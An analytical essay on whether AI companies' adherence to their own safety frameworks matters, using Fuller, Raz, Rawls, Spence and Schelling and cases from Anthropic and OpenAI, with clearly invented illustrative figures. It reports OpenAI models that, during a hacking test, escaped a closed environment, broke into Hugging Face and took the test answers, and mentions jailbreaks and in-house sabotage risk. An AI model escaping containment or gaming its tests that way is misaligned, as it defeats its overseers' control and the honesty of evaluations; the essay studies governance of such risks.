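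In a 1977 essay, Hart's student Joseph Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife. A good knife has to be sharp, whether its owner wants to cut bread or stab someone, but sharpness is not a moral quality. Raz thought that a regime could segregate people by race and keep many of them in poverty, and still satisfy the rule of law better than the Western democracies did. He saw some moral value in the rule of law, but only because it protects people from a danger that law itself creates, the arbitrary use of legal powers by officials. He compared it to honesty in the narrow sense of not deceiving anyone, which a person can achieve by saying nothing.

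Fuller believed that wicked governments find it hard to meet his requirements. In the purge of 1934, for example, Hitler had scores of people shot and then legalised the killings with a retroactive statute. But South Africa wrote apartheid into public statutes. Fuller objected that those statutes defined race too vaguely, but they had much worse faults than vagueness.

Hart was less firm than the poisoning example suggests. In 1961 he had written that the bare idea of applying a general rule contains at least the germ of justice. In *Positivism and Legality*, Waldron (2008) argues that Hart never gave Fuller a clear answer, because he sometimes suggested that these requirements have moral significance and sometimes scorned the idea.

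### Why safety is an imperfect procedure

John Rawls took a position between the two in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the consistent and impartial administration of rules, whatever they require, "justice as regularity". Regularity does not make a society just, since officials could administer slavery consistently. Yet Rawls thought officials should often apply even unjust rules consistently, because people who know what the rules demand can at least try to protect themselves, and arbitrary treatment adds a second injustice to the first. He also allowed that it may be better still to depart from an unjust rule to help someone it treats badly.

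Rawls also distinguished three relations between a procedure and its result. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses first, the procedure is perfect because there is an independent standard for a fair result, equal shares, and the procedure reliably produces it. A criminal trial is imperfect because courts should convict only the guilty, but no way of running a trial guarantees that they will. A series of fair bets is pure procedural justice because there is no independent standard for who should end up with the money. Any outcome is fair, provided that the players actually placed the bets and nobody cheated.

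Safety is like a criminal trial rather than fair betting. Following the rules of a fair bet makes the result fair, but a fair trial can still convict an innocent person. Likewise, a company can follow its framework and still release a model that helps someone kill thousands of people. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability nine times out of ten when staff run it exactly as the framework requires. A company that builds ten dangerous models can then expect to clear one of them without breaking a rule. The victims of that model would be no better off because the company had followed its procedure.

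Following a published safety framework may affect how much blame a company deserves for a disaster, just as following proper procedure affects how much blame a jury deserves for convicting an innocent person on misleading evidence. This difference in blame matters after a disaster, but it does not make one less likely.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable fits this picture less well. Tests may help people estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but they can't settle how much risk to accept, and a fair method of deciding may be the only way to do that. Rawls similarly said that where justice permits several different laws, the just one is whichever a fair legislature enacts. In the same way, no fact determines whether a company should retest its models every five months or every six, and either may be fine once somebody has chosen it properly.

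This helps a company only if its framework is already within the acceptable range and the people who bear the risk had a fair part in the choice. Frameworks usually fail the second condition. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination" on whether safeguards met the required standard. They told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about decisions to go ahead, but the public had no part in the process.

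### Fuller's requirements applied to safety frameworks

Adherence corresponds to the last of Fuller's eight requirements, that officials follow the rules. Fuller did not think this was worth much alone, since officials who faithfully carry out a secret or unintelligible rule give citizens no guidance. So even Fuller, who valued regularity, would want to know a good deal about a framework before praising a company for following it.

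Frameworks do fairly well on generality. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required full testing of any model that was notably more capable than the last one fully tested. A model counted as notably more capable after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in drawing out a model's abilities. But for cyberattacks, the company set no threshold and promised only "ongoing assessments", which is closer to deciding each case separately, as Rex did at first.

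Companies also publish their frameworks, with some gaps. Anthropic kept its list of specific weapons-related abilities confidential, though it planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. The secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list could help attackers. The harm it does is different from that of Rex's secret code, because Anthropic's staff know the rule they have to follow, and the secrecy instead affects people who might want to check whether they follow it.

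Fuller hoped that having to state rules openly would discourage bad ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, offers little support for this hope. Five of the nine had published safety frameworks, and the highest grade for frameworks was Anthropic's B-. The reviewers found that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that outside oversight was weak, so having to publish their rules had not stopped companies from writing undemanding ones.

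Retroactive rules are less of a problem for frameworks, because companies do not use them to punish anyone for past conduct. The nearest equivalent would be choosing a test after seeing how the model performs. Anthropic's first policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a requirement to make a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It said that fixed tests can miss new risks, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change probably improved testing, but it also made it easier for the company to fit its case to the results.

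The record on clarity is mixed. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks in its policy for testing a model's autonomy, and it later acknowledged that one reading of the text required it to update the policy first. Version 2.2 had the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolve unintended ambiguities, whereas in court neither party decides what a disputed clause means.

The same version nearly contradicts itself on the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It requires strong protection against criminal gangs and corporate spies, but exempts theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. A gang that took over such an employee's account would seem to fall under both the requirement and the exemption.

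Anthropic's first policy also required something the company could not reliably do. It called for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a model that passed its tests should stay below the danger level even after a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic's techniques could not predict this confidently, so in one area its staff relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Fuller warned that when a law requires the impossible, officials either commit an injustice by enforcing it or look the other way, and people then lose respect for the law in general. A company with an impossible rule ought to change it, even though each change makes the framework less constant. Fuller accepted that his requirements could conflict in this way, and he never asked for rules to stay the same forever.

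### Rules rewritten shortly before they apply

Fuller thought that frequent changes to the law do much the same harm as retroactive laws, because in both cases people cannot count on the rules that were in force when they made their plans. A company that dislikes one of its own rules can rewrite it, while a citizen who dislikes a law has to obey it, break it or campaign against it.

Suppose a company's framework governs ten decisions, and in eight of them the company would have done what the rules require anyway. Just before each of the other two, it changes the rule to allow what it wants to do. It has never breached its framework, but it has acted exactly as it would have with no rules.

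Anthropic faced a suspicion of this kind in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. The company could not clearly rule out that the model would give novices significant help with biological weapons, and decided to release it under the ASL-3 standard, which it had not used before. Among other things, that standard required protecting the model's weights from theft. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 31 March, had committed the company to "mitigate most insider risk", except from highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

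On 14 May, eight days before releasing the model, Anthropic narrowed this to "basic insider risk", the risk from employees without access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, now counted as a sophisticated insider, and the standard no longer covered them.

Anthropic called the revision minor and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. Amateur weapon-makers become a danger when many people can use an unguarded model. The company thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to lead to this, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. For models that could automate AI research, it mainly worried that the model might sabotage the company's work from within, which could happen without theft.

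Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company adopted the ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed it. The company had put in place more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's weights, and it promised to keep working on defences against more sophisticated insider threats.

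These reasons deserve some weight, though a thief who leaked the model could also put it in the hands of many people. But they don't explain the timing, because they applied just as well on 31 March, when Anthropic made the broader commitment. The company's security may have met the new standard but not the old one. It may also have met both, or Anthropic may have had temporary measures in place, which its policy allowed. Outsiders could not tell which was true, and they did not know how many employees the exemption covered.

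Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, objected to a different change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic told Lovely that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. It did, but the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning of those abilities. The main version history on Anthropic's website described the new promise but not the withdrawal, which readers could find only in the linked documents.

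When Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can reverse it without public scrutiny, a spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy at any time and cited the board's role in approving changes. But board approval would not stop a change that the chief executive and the board both wanted because a release was approaching.

A late revision can still be honest. Companies write rules for models that do not yet exist, and they are likely to discover mistakes in a rule when they are about to apply it, because that is when their staff study it most closely. The revision is honest if the company would have made the same change even if it had comfortably met the old rule. Outsiders cannot observe this, but a company could remove most of the doubt by applying any looser rule only to models that it begins testing after the change. It could still tighten its rules immediately.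 Under this policy, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 or adopt interim measures that gave the same level of assurance.

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified dangers. Anthropic did so in its February revision. The review panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One panel member thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general.

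Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. The finding also combines two complaints that Fuller would have kept apart. One is that companies withdrew pledges, and the other is about exceptions that apply when competitors are less careful. An exception that a company states in advance is part of the rule, so using it does not change the rule. But the exception makes the rule harder to plan around, because nobody can tell what the company will do without also predicting what its competitors will do.

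The panel's complaints also suggest that most critics are not concerned with constancy. Anthropic published four versions of its policy, 3.0 to 3.3, between 24 February and 26 May 2026, which is a lot of change by Fuller's standard. But version 3.1 mostly clarified the wording, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of risk reports, and the only change the panel asked Anthropic to reverse was the retreat on pausing in version 3.0.

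Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, complained in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. He was objecting to what the new rules permit, and his objection would be just as serious if the rules had always permitted it. If keeping the same rules were good in itself, critics should also object when companies suddenly tighten them, and they generally don't.

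### Whom the rules are for

Suddenly tightening a law can be unfair because the people who must obey it may have had no chance to adjust. A driver who knows the speed limit can avoid a fine by slowing down, but a secret limit would take that choice away. Kristen Rundle treats human agency as the key idea in Fuller's thought. Bennett discusses her book on Fuller in *Leaving the Hart-Fuller Debate and Reclaiming Fuller*.

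A safety framework binds the company that wrote it. Anthropic, for example, does not need notice of its own rules and suffers no indignity if it changes them overnight. The framework requires nothing of the people exposed to the risk, and they can't avoid an epidemic by reading a company's threshold for biological weapons and changing their behavior.

The principle that officials should treat like cases alike does not apply well to safety frameworks either. A court that is lenient to one defendant and not to another in the same position wrongs the second. Safety frameworks, however, mostly deal with AI models. If a company tests one model thoroughly and an equally capable one carelessly, people can complain that the second model may be dangerous, but they have no separate complaint that the company treated the two models unequally.

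Fuller's argument applies much better where a framework governs people. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to set criteria for giving trusted users a version of a model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers might sometimes block legitimate requests. Suppose a vaccine researcher meets the published criteria, but the company turns her down and accepts another applicant just like her. She has the sort of grievance Fuller had in mind, and so does an employee who is fired for reporting a breach after the company promised him protection. The company has wronged them both, whether or not it has made a catastrophe more likely. Consistent rule-following therefore has some value of its own, but mainly in the parts of a framework that deal with users and staff.

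For people exposed to the risk from AI models, a safety framework is more like a published police policy on when officers may shoot than like a speed limit. The policy binds the police and requires nothing of residents. Residents still have reason to want the police to follow it, even if it is too permissive, because they can learn from it what the police claim the right to do, and can then object to it or compare it with what officers did. People exposed to AI risk can use a framework in the same way. They have less power to change it, since they can't vote out a company's board, but they can press lawmakers for stricter rules.

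Raz's comparison with honesty describes what is left of Fuller's argument here. A company that publishes nothing about its precautions deceives nobody about them. Once it publishes a framework, readers form beliefs about how it is handling a danger to them, and those beliefs become false if the company secretly departs from the framework. People have an interest in not being misled about the danger even when they can do little about it, so adherence is worth something to them even when the framework is weak. But the company can avoid misleading them equally well by announcing that it will no longer follow the framework, and in that case Fuller's argument supports no more than Scanlon's duty to warn did. Anthropic published its May 2025 change, but in a footnote and eight days before the release, which left people little time to object.

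## What following or breaking a framework reveals about a company

Whether a company follows its framework is useful evidence about the company only if companies that follow easy rules are also more likely to get hard judgements right. If they are, a breach matters even to people who were promised nothing, and even if the broken rule did nothing for safety.

Meeting a framework's deadlines is evidence that a company will judge dangerous models well only if the two have a common cause. Plausible causes include staff who know what the framework demands and managers who will delay a launch when a check is unfinished, since both tasks require them. But hard judgements also take technical insight, which isn't needed to meet a deadline, so a company with good lawyers could meet every date and still misjudge a model. Hospitals and factories have records long enough to show whether compliance is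 associated with safety, but for AI companies there are only a few cases, most of them disputed.

### The Mythos risk discussion

In spring 2026 a critic made this argument against Anthropic over Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February, required the company to supplement its regular risk reports in two cases. When it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest report, it had to publish a discussion of how that model changed the report's analysis. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

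Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, the day the policy took effect, and later gave a small group of outside customers access. On 7 April it published the risk discussion and announced Project Glasswing, a programme in which other organisations would use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations had access. According to the announcement, many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

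*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this earlier access was a public deployment, so the discussion came weeks late. The policy did not define “public deployment”. But in the system card, which describes a new model's tests and behaviour, Anthropic said it published the discussion because it was required to do so when releasing a more capable model, even though the general public still could not use Mythos. The critic reasoned that if access for 40 organisations counted as a release, access for the launch partners should have counted too, especially since a misbehaving model inside those companies could do damage across much of the internet.

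A commenter replied that there had been no breach, because a model is publicly deployed when a member of the general public can use it, and the public could not use Mythos even after 7 April. Anthropic would then have published its discussion before it had to. The awkward passage in the system card might have come from an older card, or from a time when Anthropic still planned a general release. This is a fair reading of the words, but it means the policy has rules for internal use and for general release, and none for the kind of access that Mythos had. Another commenter was tired of the defence that a commitment was weaker than it sounded, and thought that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments.

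The critic was less sure about the 30-day rule. Thirty days from 24 February ended on 25 March, 13 days before Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April. But the 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that Mythos posed significant extra risk, and the policy set no date by which it had to decide. If Anthropic made that determination on 9 March or later, it met the deadline, and if it never did, no deadline applied. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the published discussion, put the risk of harmful actions by the model itself at "very low, but higher than for previous models", which does not settle whether the increase was significant.

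The critic thought none of this mattered much for catastrophic risk, except as a possible sign of an "organizational inability to create and follow a checklist". People who supervise more powerful systems will have to decide much harder questions than what counts as a public deployment, under at least as much time pressure.

The way Anthropic wrote the policy is also evidence about the company, whether or not it breached the policy. In 2024, after an ambiguity in its first policy caused trouble, Anthropic said it intended to clarify ambiguities proactively. Sixteen months later, it adopted a policy in which one duty began with an undefined event and another with an undated decision by Anthropic. It revised its approach to these updates on 26 May, in version 3.3.

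### How far one rule should move an estimate

Some made-up numbers show how much an observer can learn from a kept or broken rule. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is reliable, meaning that it handles dangerous models carefully and honestly. The observer then sees the company keep or break one rule.

| Illustrative rule | Reliable companies keep it | Unreliable companies keep it | Estimate after it is kept | Estimate after a breach |
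|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Costly | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

These figures can be worked out for a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half of them reliable. In this group, 95 reliable companies and 80 unreliable ones keep the easy rule, so 95 of the 175 that keep it are reliable, or 54%. Of the 25 that break it, 5 are reliable, or 20%. Of the 80 companies that keep the costly rule, 70 are reliable, or about 88%.

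Keeping an easy rule therefore counts only a little in a company's favor, because almost every company does it, but breaking one counts heavily against it. On these numbers, a company would have to keep about eight easy rules to make up for a single breach. Even that assumes each rule is a separate test of the company, and one competent compliance officer might keep all eight. Breaking the hard rule counts against a company about as much as breaking the easy one, but keeping it counts far more in the company's favor.

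An observer who thought it equally likely that Anthropic had and had not broken an easy rule over Mythos would put the chance that the company is reliable at 37%, halfway between the estimates for no breach (54%) and a certain breach (20%). That is a large drop for a dispute about wording, and it depends on assuming that unreliable companies break such rules four times as often as reliable ones. Reliable companies also break badly written rules by accident. If they broke this one 30% of the time and unreliable companies 40%, even a certain breach would lower the estimate only to 43%.

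The number of alleged breaches is also not enough to judge a company by. The critic built the case against Anthropic almost entirely from Anthropic's own publications, including the date of first internal use and the remark about partners' earlier access. A company that published less would have given the critic less evidence, and its record would look cleaner.

Easy rules also lose their value as evidence once companies know that people are watching whether they keep them. Hiring someone to track deadlines costs little, and an unreliable company can do it without becoming more careful about its models. If unreliable companies came to keep the easy rule 94% of the time, keeping it would leave the estimate at 50%, and breaking it would lower the estimate only to 45%.

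### When following a rule is expensive

Costly rules are harder to fake. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a degree could help an employer pick out able applicants even if it taught them nothing useful. It works if the degree is harder for less able people to get, so hard that the better job is not worth the effort to them. The general condition is:

cost to a careful company < benefit of being trusted < cost to a careless company

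Suppose being trusted is worth $100 million to an AI company. Pausing work on a model costs a careful company $60 million, because its safeguards are nearly ready, and a careless one $150 million, because it has to build them from scratch. Only the careful company will pause, so outsiders can tell from the pause which kind of company it is. But if a scandal raises the value of trust to $200 million, both will pause, and outsiders won't be able to tell them apart that way.

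Burdensome rules seldom produce this kind of evidence, because a company can rewrite them before it has to obey them. Anthropic narrowed its rule on theft by insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and withdrew its commitment to pause before it had to honour it. Neither change was a breach, but neither reassured outsiders as much as seeing the company follow the original rule despite the burden would have. The best candidate for adherence to a burdensome rule is OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026, which followed an argument about whether the company should have stopped earlier.

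### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development if a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

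In July two of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol (already on sale) and a more capable prototype, broke out of a closed test environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were taking a test of hacking ability, with some of their safeguards turned down, when they used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and took the test answers from its database.

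*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several safety experts thought this met the definition of Critical. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed it. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, thought the models crossed the threshold on a plain reading. He conceded that the words "of all severity levels" left room for doubt, since the threshold might require a more serious exploit, such as one that takes control of an operating system's core. That doubt affects only one of the two tests. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and referred to its continuing review.

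A week after its first announcement, OpenAI added that the prototype had never been meant for release. It had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access. So OpenAI did much of what a Critical rating would have required, without giving the prototype that rating. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it called Astra the first model it had given that rating.

The rule has the same weakness as Anthropic's 30-day rule. In practice the duty begins when the company reaches a conclusion, and the company controls when that happens. An unreliable company can keep a rule like this almost as often as a reliable one by not reaching the conclusion. If a company has never declared that a rule to halt applied, an observer learns little from its never having broken the rule, however expensive a halt would be.

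OpenAI did reach an inconvenient conclusion about Astra, and on incomplete evidence. It published its warning on 7 August, the day after it decided that it could not rule out Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown that followed as required by the framework. But OpenAI did not stop all work on the model. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for only two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer, but restarted it on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical.

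OpenAI can still say that it followed the framework. The framework calls for a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, not until they are all in place, and OpenAI published an outline of its stricter controls along with the warning. Outsiders could not judge whether that outline amounted to a Critical standard, because the framework left OpenAI to write the standard.

The slowdown was expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. A careless company would have been less willing to accept this. But OpenAI also had other reasons to accept it. Its models had just broken through its own network, so better security protected the company as well as the public. More than 1,000 technology workers had also signed a petition for a coordinated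 slowdown, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). In Spence's terms, the benefit of being trusted had gone up, so a careless company was more likely to have done the same.

The warning was also good publicity for the model. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards over* (Fiegerman, 2026) quotes a post from that day in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, called Astra powerful and hoped the delay would not be "too long". The delay was not long, and OpenAI released the model in September. The company's *Safety overview* presents Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

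Even with these caveats, outsiders can learn more about OpenAI from the August slowdown than from a report published on time. Some of the slowdown is evidence of caution rather than adherence to the framework, because OpenAI linked the two-week stop to the Hugging Face incident as well as to Astra, and a company with no framework might have stopped after the same incident. The framework had more to do with the warning of 7 August. Without a published threshold, OpenAI would have had less reason to say publicly that an unreleased model might be this dangerous, and outsiders could hardly have found out on their own.

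How a company settles doubtful cases is also evidence, even when each decision is defensible. In February, critics had said that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, and that this broke California law. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. If a reliable company settles a doubtful case in its own favour half the time, and an unreliable one does so nine times in ten, then two such decisions, over GPT-5.3-Codex and the July prototype, would lower the estimated probability that OpenAI is reliable from 50% to 24%. The decision to treat Astra as possibly Critical went against the company's interest, and including it would raise the estimate to 61%. The rates are invented, but the example shows that judging a company only by the case in the news can be misleading.

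### Lapses that companies report themselves

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and missed three other requirements. The lapse counts slightly against the company, but its willingness to admit the lapse counts in its favour, since outsiders would probably never have noticed the delay.

These effects can cancel out exactly. Suppose only the company can see whether it has broken a rule. Reliable companies break it 5% of the time and admit 80% of their breaches, while unreliable ones break it 20% of the time and admit 20%. Then 4% of each group will admit a breach and 96% will say nothing, so an observer who sees a 50% chance that the company is reliable should stay at 50% in either case. But if a journalist uncovers a breach that the company had hidden, the estimate should drop to 6%. People who treat an admitted breach as harshly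 as a hidden one ignore most of what they could learn and give companies a reason to keep quiet.

The 2024 admission did Anthropic little harm. The company made it while introducing a new policy that had already dealt with some of the problems. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. More flexible rules would reduce future breaches even if the company became no more careful. Better tracking would be a real improvement, but the Mythos dispute raises some doubt about how much progress the company had made on this by 2026.

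In the Mythos risk discussion, Anthropic admitted that while developing the model it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which is more serious than publishing a document late. It did not think the errors made Mythos significantly dangerous, but it wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". This fits the critic's theory that trouble with paperwork and trouble with harder work go together, though one model at one company cannot establish a correlation. Readers learned of the errors because the company published the document its policy called for, and in this case the required content was much more informative than the publication date.

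The public may not hear about every breach. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic lets employees report suspected violations anonymously, promises to investigate, and updates its board every quarter. If it confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it says only that it "may" tell the public. So if Anthropic announces no breaches in a given year, it may still have found some and not disclosed them.

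### How often companies keep voluntary commitments

A starting estimate of 50% is arbitrary, but the record of earlier commitments offers a rough check on it. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including on testing their models and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on eight commitments, using the companies' public disclosures. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it.

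These scores are closer to a measure of how much outsiders could confirm than of how often companies kept their word. A company that guarded its weights well but told nobody would also have scored zero. An average of about half does not mean that half of the companies are reliable. But the scores suggest that visibly keeping an easy commitment is less common than the 80% assumed for unreliable companies in the example. If unreliable companies visibly kept an easy commitment only 40% of the time, seeing a company keep one would raise the estimate from 50% to 70%, not 54%.

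That would still be an estimate of reliability, and a reliable company can fail at something its commitments barely covered. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face a year after Wang and her colleagues ranked the company first.

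## When being bound by a rule makes decisions better or worse

A safety framework can also change what a company decides, whether or not anyone outside is watching. A manager who has to choose between a launch date and an unfinished safety test has a commercial reason to conclude that the test doesn't matter much. If the company had already settled that no model goes out before its tests are complete, the launch date would have less influence on the decision. Following the rule would then be valuable because it prevented bad decisions. But a company that follows a rule will also make some bad decisions because of it.

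### Binding a later decision

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling discusses people who know they will want the wrong thing when the time comes. Someone decides in the evening to get up at six but expects to want to stay in bed, so he puts the alarm clock across the room. Schelling contrasts this with ordinary changes of taste. A person who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want dinner, but he still plans for it because he doesn't object to the appetite he will have by evening.

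Binding oneself in advance (precommitment) makes sense if the earlier judgement deserves more trust than the later one. Elster's *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003) discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a calm decision meant to prevent heated ones. This fits an AI company's framework only in part. The people who write a framework usually do so without a launch waiting on the answer, but they know less about the models than the people who apply it later. They may not be entirely calm either. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, recalls that hopes for strict regulation were then near their peak. Schelling noticed a similar bias in himself. He wrote about alarm clocks only when he was awake, so his writing left out the point of view he had when he wanted to stay in bed.

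Schelling also explains why a promise to oneself is weak. The law enforces many promises to other people, but "One may not contract with himself", because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. A man who promises himself never to smoke can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. A company that can rewrite its own framework can release itself in much the same way.

People get round this by making it slow or awkward to change their minds. They ask friends to keep watch, and legislatures require a second reading before they pass a bill. A delay works well against an impulse that soon passes. Anthropic's procedure makes changes somewhat harder, and version 3.0 took about a year, but the company narrowed its rule on insider theft eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. A compulsory wait of several months would have prevented that. It would help less with competition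 between AI companies, which lasts for years, because a company that wanted to loosen a rule to keep up would probably still want to after the wait.

### Rules for people who judge well

Precommitment protects against judgement that gets worse under pressure. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a policymaker with good intentions and accurate information can also do better under a rule. For example, a government may want nobody to build houses on a flood plain, but be willing to protect any that are already there. If it decides each case on its merits, people will build because they can predict that it will protect them with dams. Each decision to build a dam is sensible once the houses are there, but a firm commitment not to build dams would have deterred people from building the houses in the first place.

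The same reasoning applies to inflation, which Kydland and Prescott connect to unemployment by a simple equation:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

A government can lower unemployment by creating more inflation than people expect. But people learn to expect it, and once expected and actual inflation are equal, unemployment returns to its natural rate while inflation stays high. A government that had to keep prices stable would have the same unemployment without the inflation.

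Something similar can happen inside an AI company. Suppose managers will always release a finished model, even if a safeguard is missing, because delaying the release is very expensive. Engineers who know this have less reason to build the safeguard early, so it isn't ready when the model is, and the managers release the model without it. If the engineers had believed the launch would wait for the safeguard, they would have started sooner, and the launch might not have had to wait.

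Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple enough that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and hard to change except in an emergency. One possibility they suggested was a two-year delay before new economic rules took effect. Two years is a long time in AI, and a safety rule that couldn't be changed for that long could easily require a test that was no longer useful.

### The charge of rule worship

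The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought it irrational to keep a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he imagines a nautical almanac that gives sailors their correct position 99% of the time. A sailor in a hurry should use it. But if he has time to calculate his position directly, is sure of his working, and gets a different answer, it would be absurd to steer by the almanac. Smart calls the equivalent attitude in ethics "superstitious rule-worship". An AI company would show this attitude if it spent a month repeating a test it knew to be broken, because its framework named it.

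Unlike Smart's sailor, people often can't be sure of their calculations. Smart gives the example of an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce. The man will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he is more likely to be right if he trusts the conventional rule than if he calculates. A company judging whether its own product is too dangerous to sell has the same problem. By Smart's argument, it can justify sticking to its framework under commercial pressure, but only as protection against its own bias.

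Smart also treats blame as a separate act with its own consequences, so it can be right to break a rule and also right for others to condemn the breach. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company broke its framework for a good reason or a selfish one, so they may do best to criticise it either way.

Joseph Raz's account of rules offers an answer to the charge of rule worship. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999), he treats a rule as both a reason to do what it requires and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on some of the competing considerations. In one of his examples, an investor, Ann, has until midnight to accept a complicated offer. She is exhausted and doesn't trust her judgement, so she turns the offer down without deciding whether it is a good one. Her tiredness is a good reason not to judge the offer on its merits, even though it has no bearing on what those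 merits are.

On this account, a rule that testing must finish before release would exclude the launch date or a rival's new model as a reason to release early, but it need not exclude the discovery that the test is broken. A company can therefore take the rule seriously and still depart from it for a reason the rule doesn't exclude.

Raz's account also limits what a rule can add. Himma's *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (2024) quotes Raz as writing that a rule "merely relays the force of the reasons" behind it. If a company based a threshold on a bad estimate of what is dangerous, the rule gives it little reason to comply.

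Himma thinks exclusionary reasons are unnecessary, because Ann can count her tiredness as a strong reason against considering the offer and weigh it in the usual way. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, describes another view, that an earlier decision is only evidence of what is best. Ulysses trusted the decision he made before he heard the Sirens because he judged better then, but his decision did not change which course was right. For a safety framework, all these views lead to much the same practical question of whether the rule produces better decisions than the judgement it replaces.

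### How good the rule has to be

Suppose a company makes half of its safety decisions calmly and half under commercial pressure. When its managers use their own judgement, they get 5% of the calm decisions wrong and 30% of the pressured ones, or 17.5% overall. The table compares this with some alternatives. All the figures are invented.

| How the company decides | Errors when calm | Errors under pressure | Errors overall |
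|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' judgement | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Good rule | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Poor rule | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Good rule, dropped in half of the pressured decisions | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Judgement when calm, poor rule under pressure | 5% | 25% | 15% |

The company follows both rules perfectly, but only the good one leads to better decisions than the managers' judgement. The benefit of being bound therefore depends on what the rule requires, and also on how often the company is under pressure. The good rule is better than the managers' judgement if more than a fifth of decisions are made under pressure, and the poor rule is better only if more than four-fifths are.

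If managers drop the good rule in half of the cases where they most need it, they lose two-thirds of the reduction in errors. A framework that the company can rewrite before a launch has this weakness. The last row shows that even a poor rule could help if the company used it only under pressure. But the managers would have to recognise that they were under pressure, and people whose judgement is distorted often don't notice until after others have.

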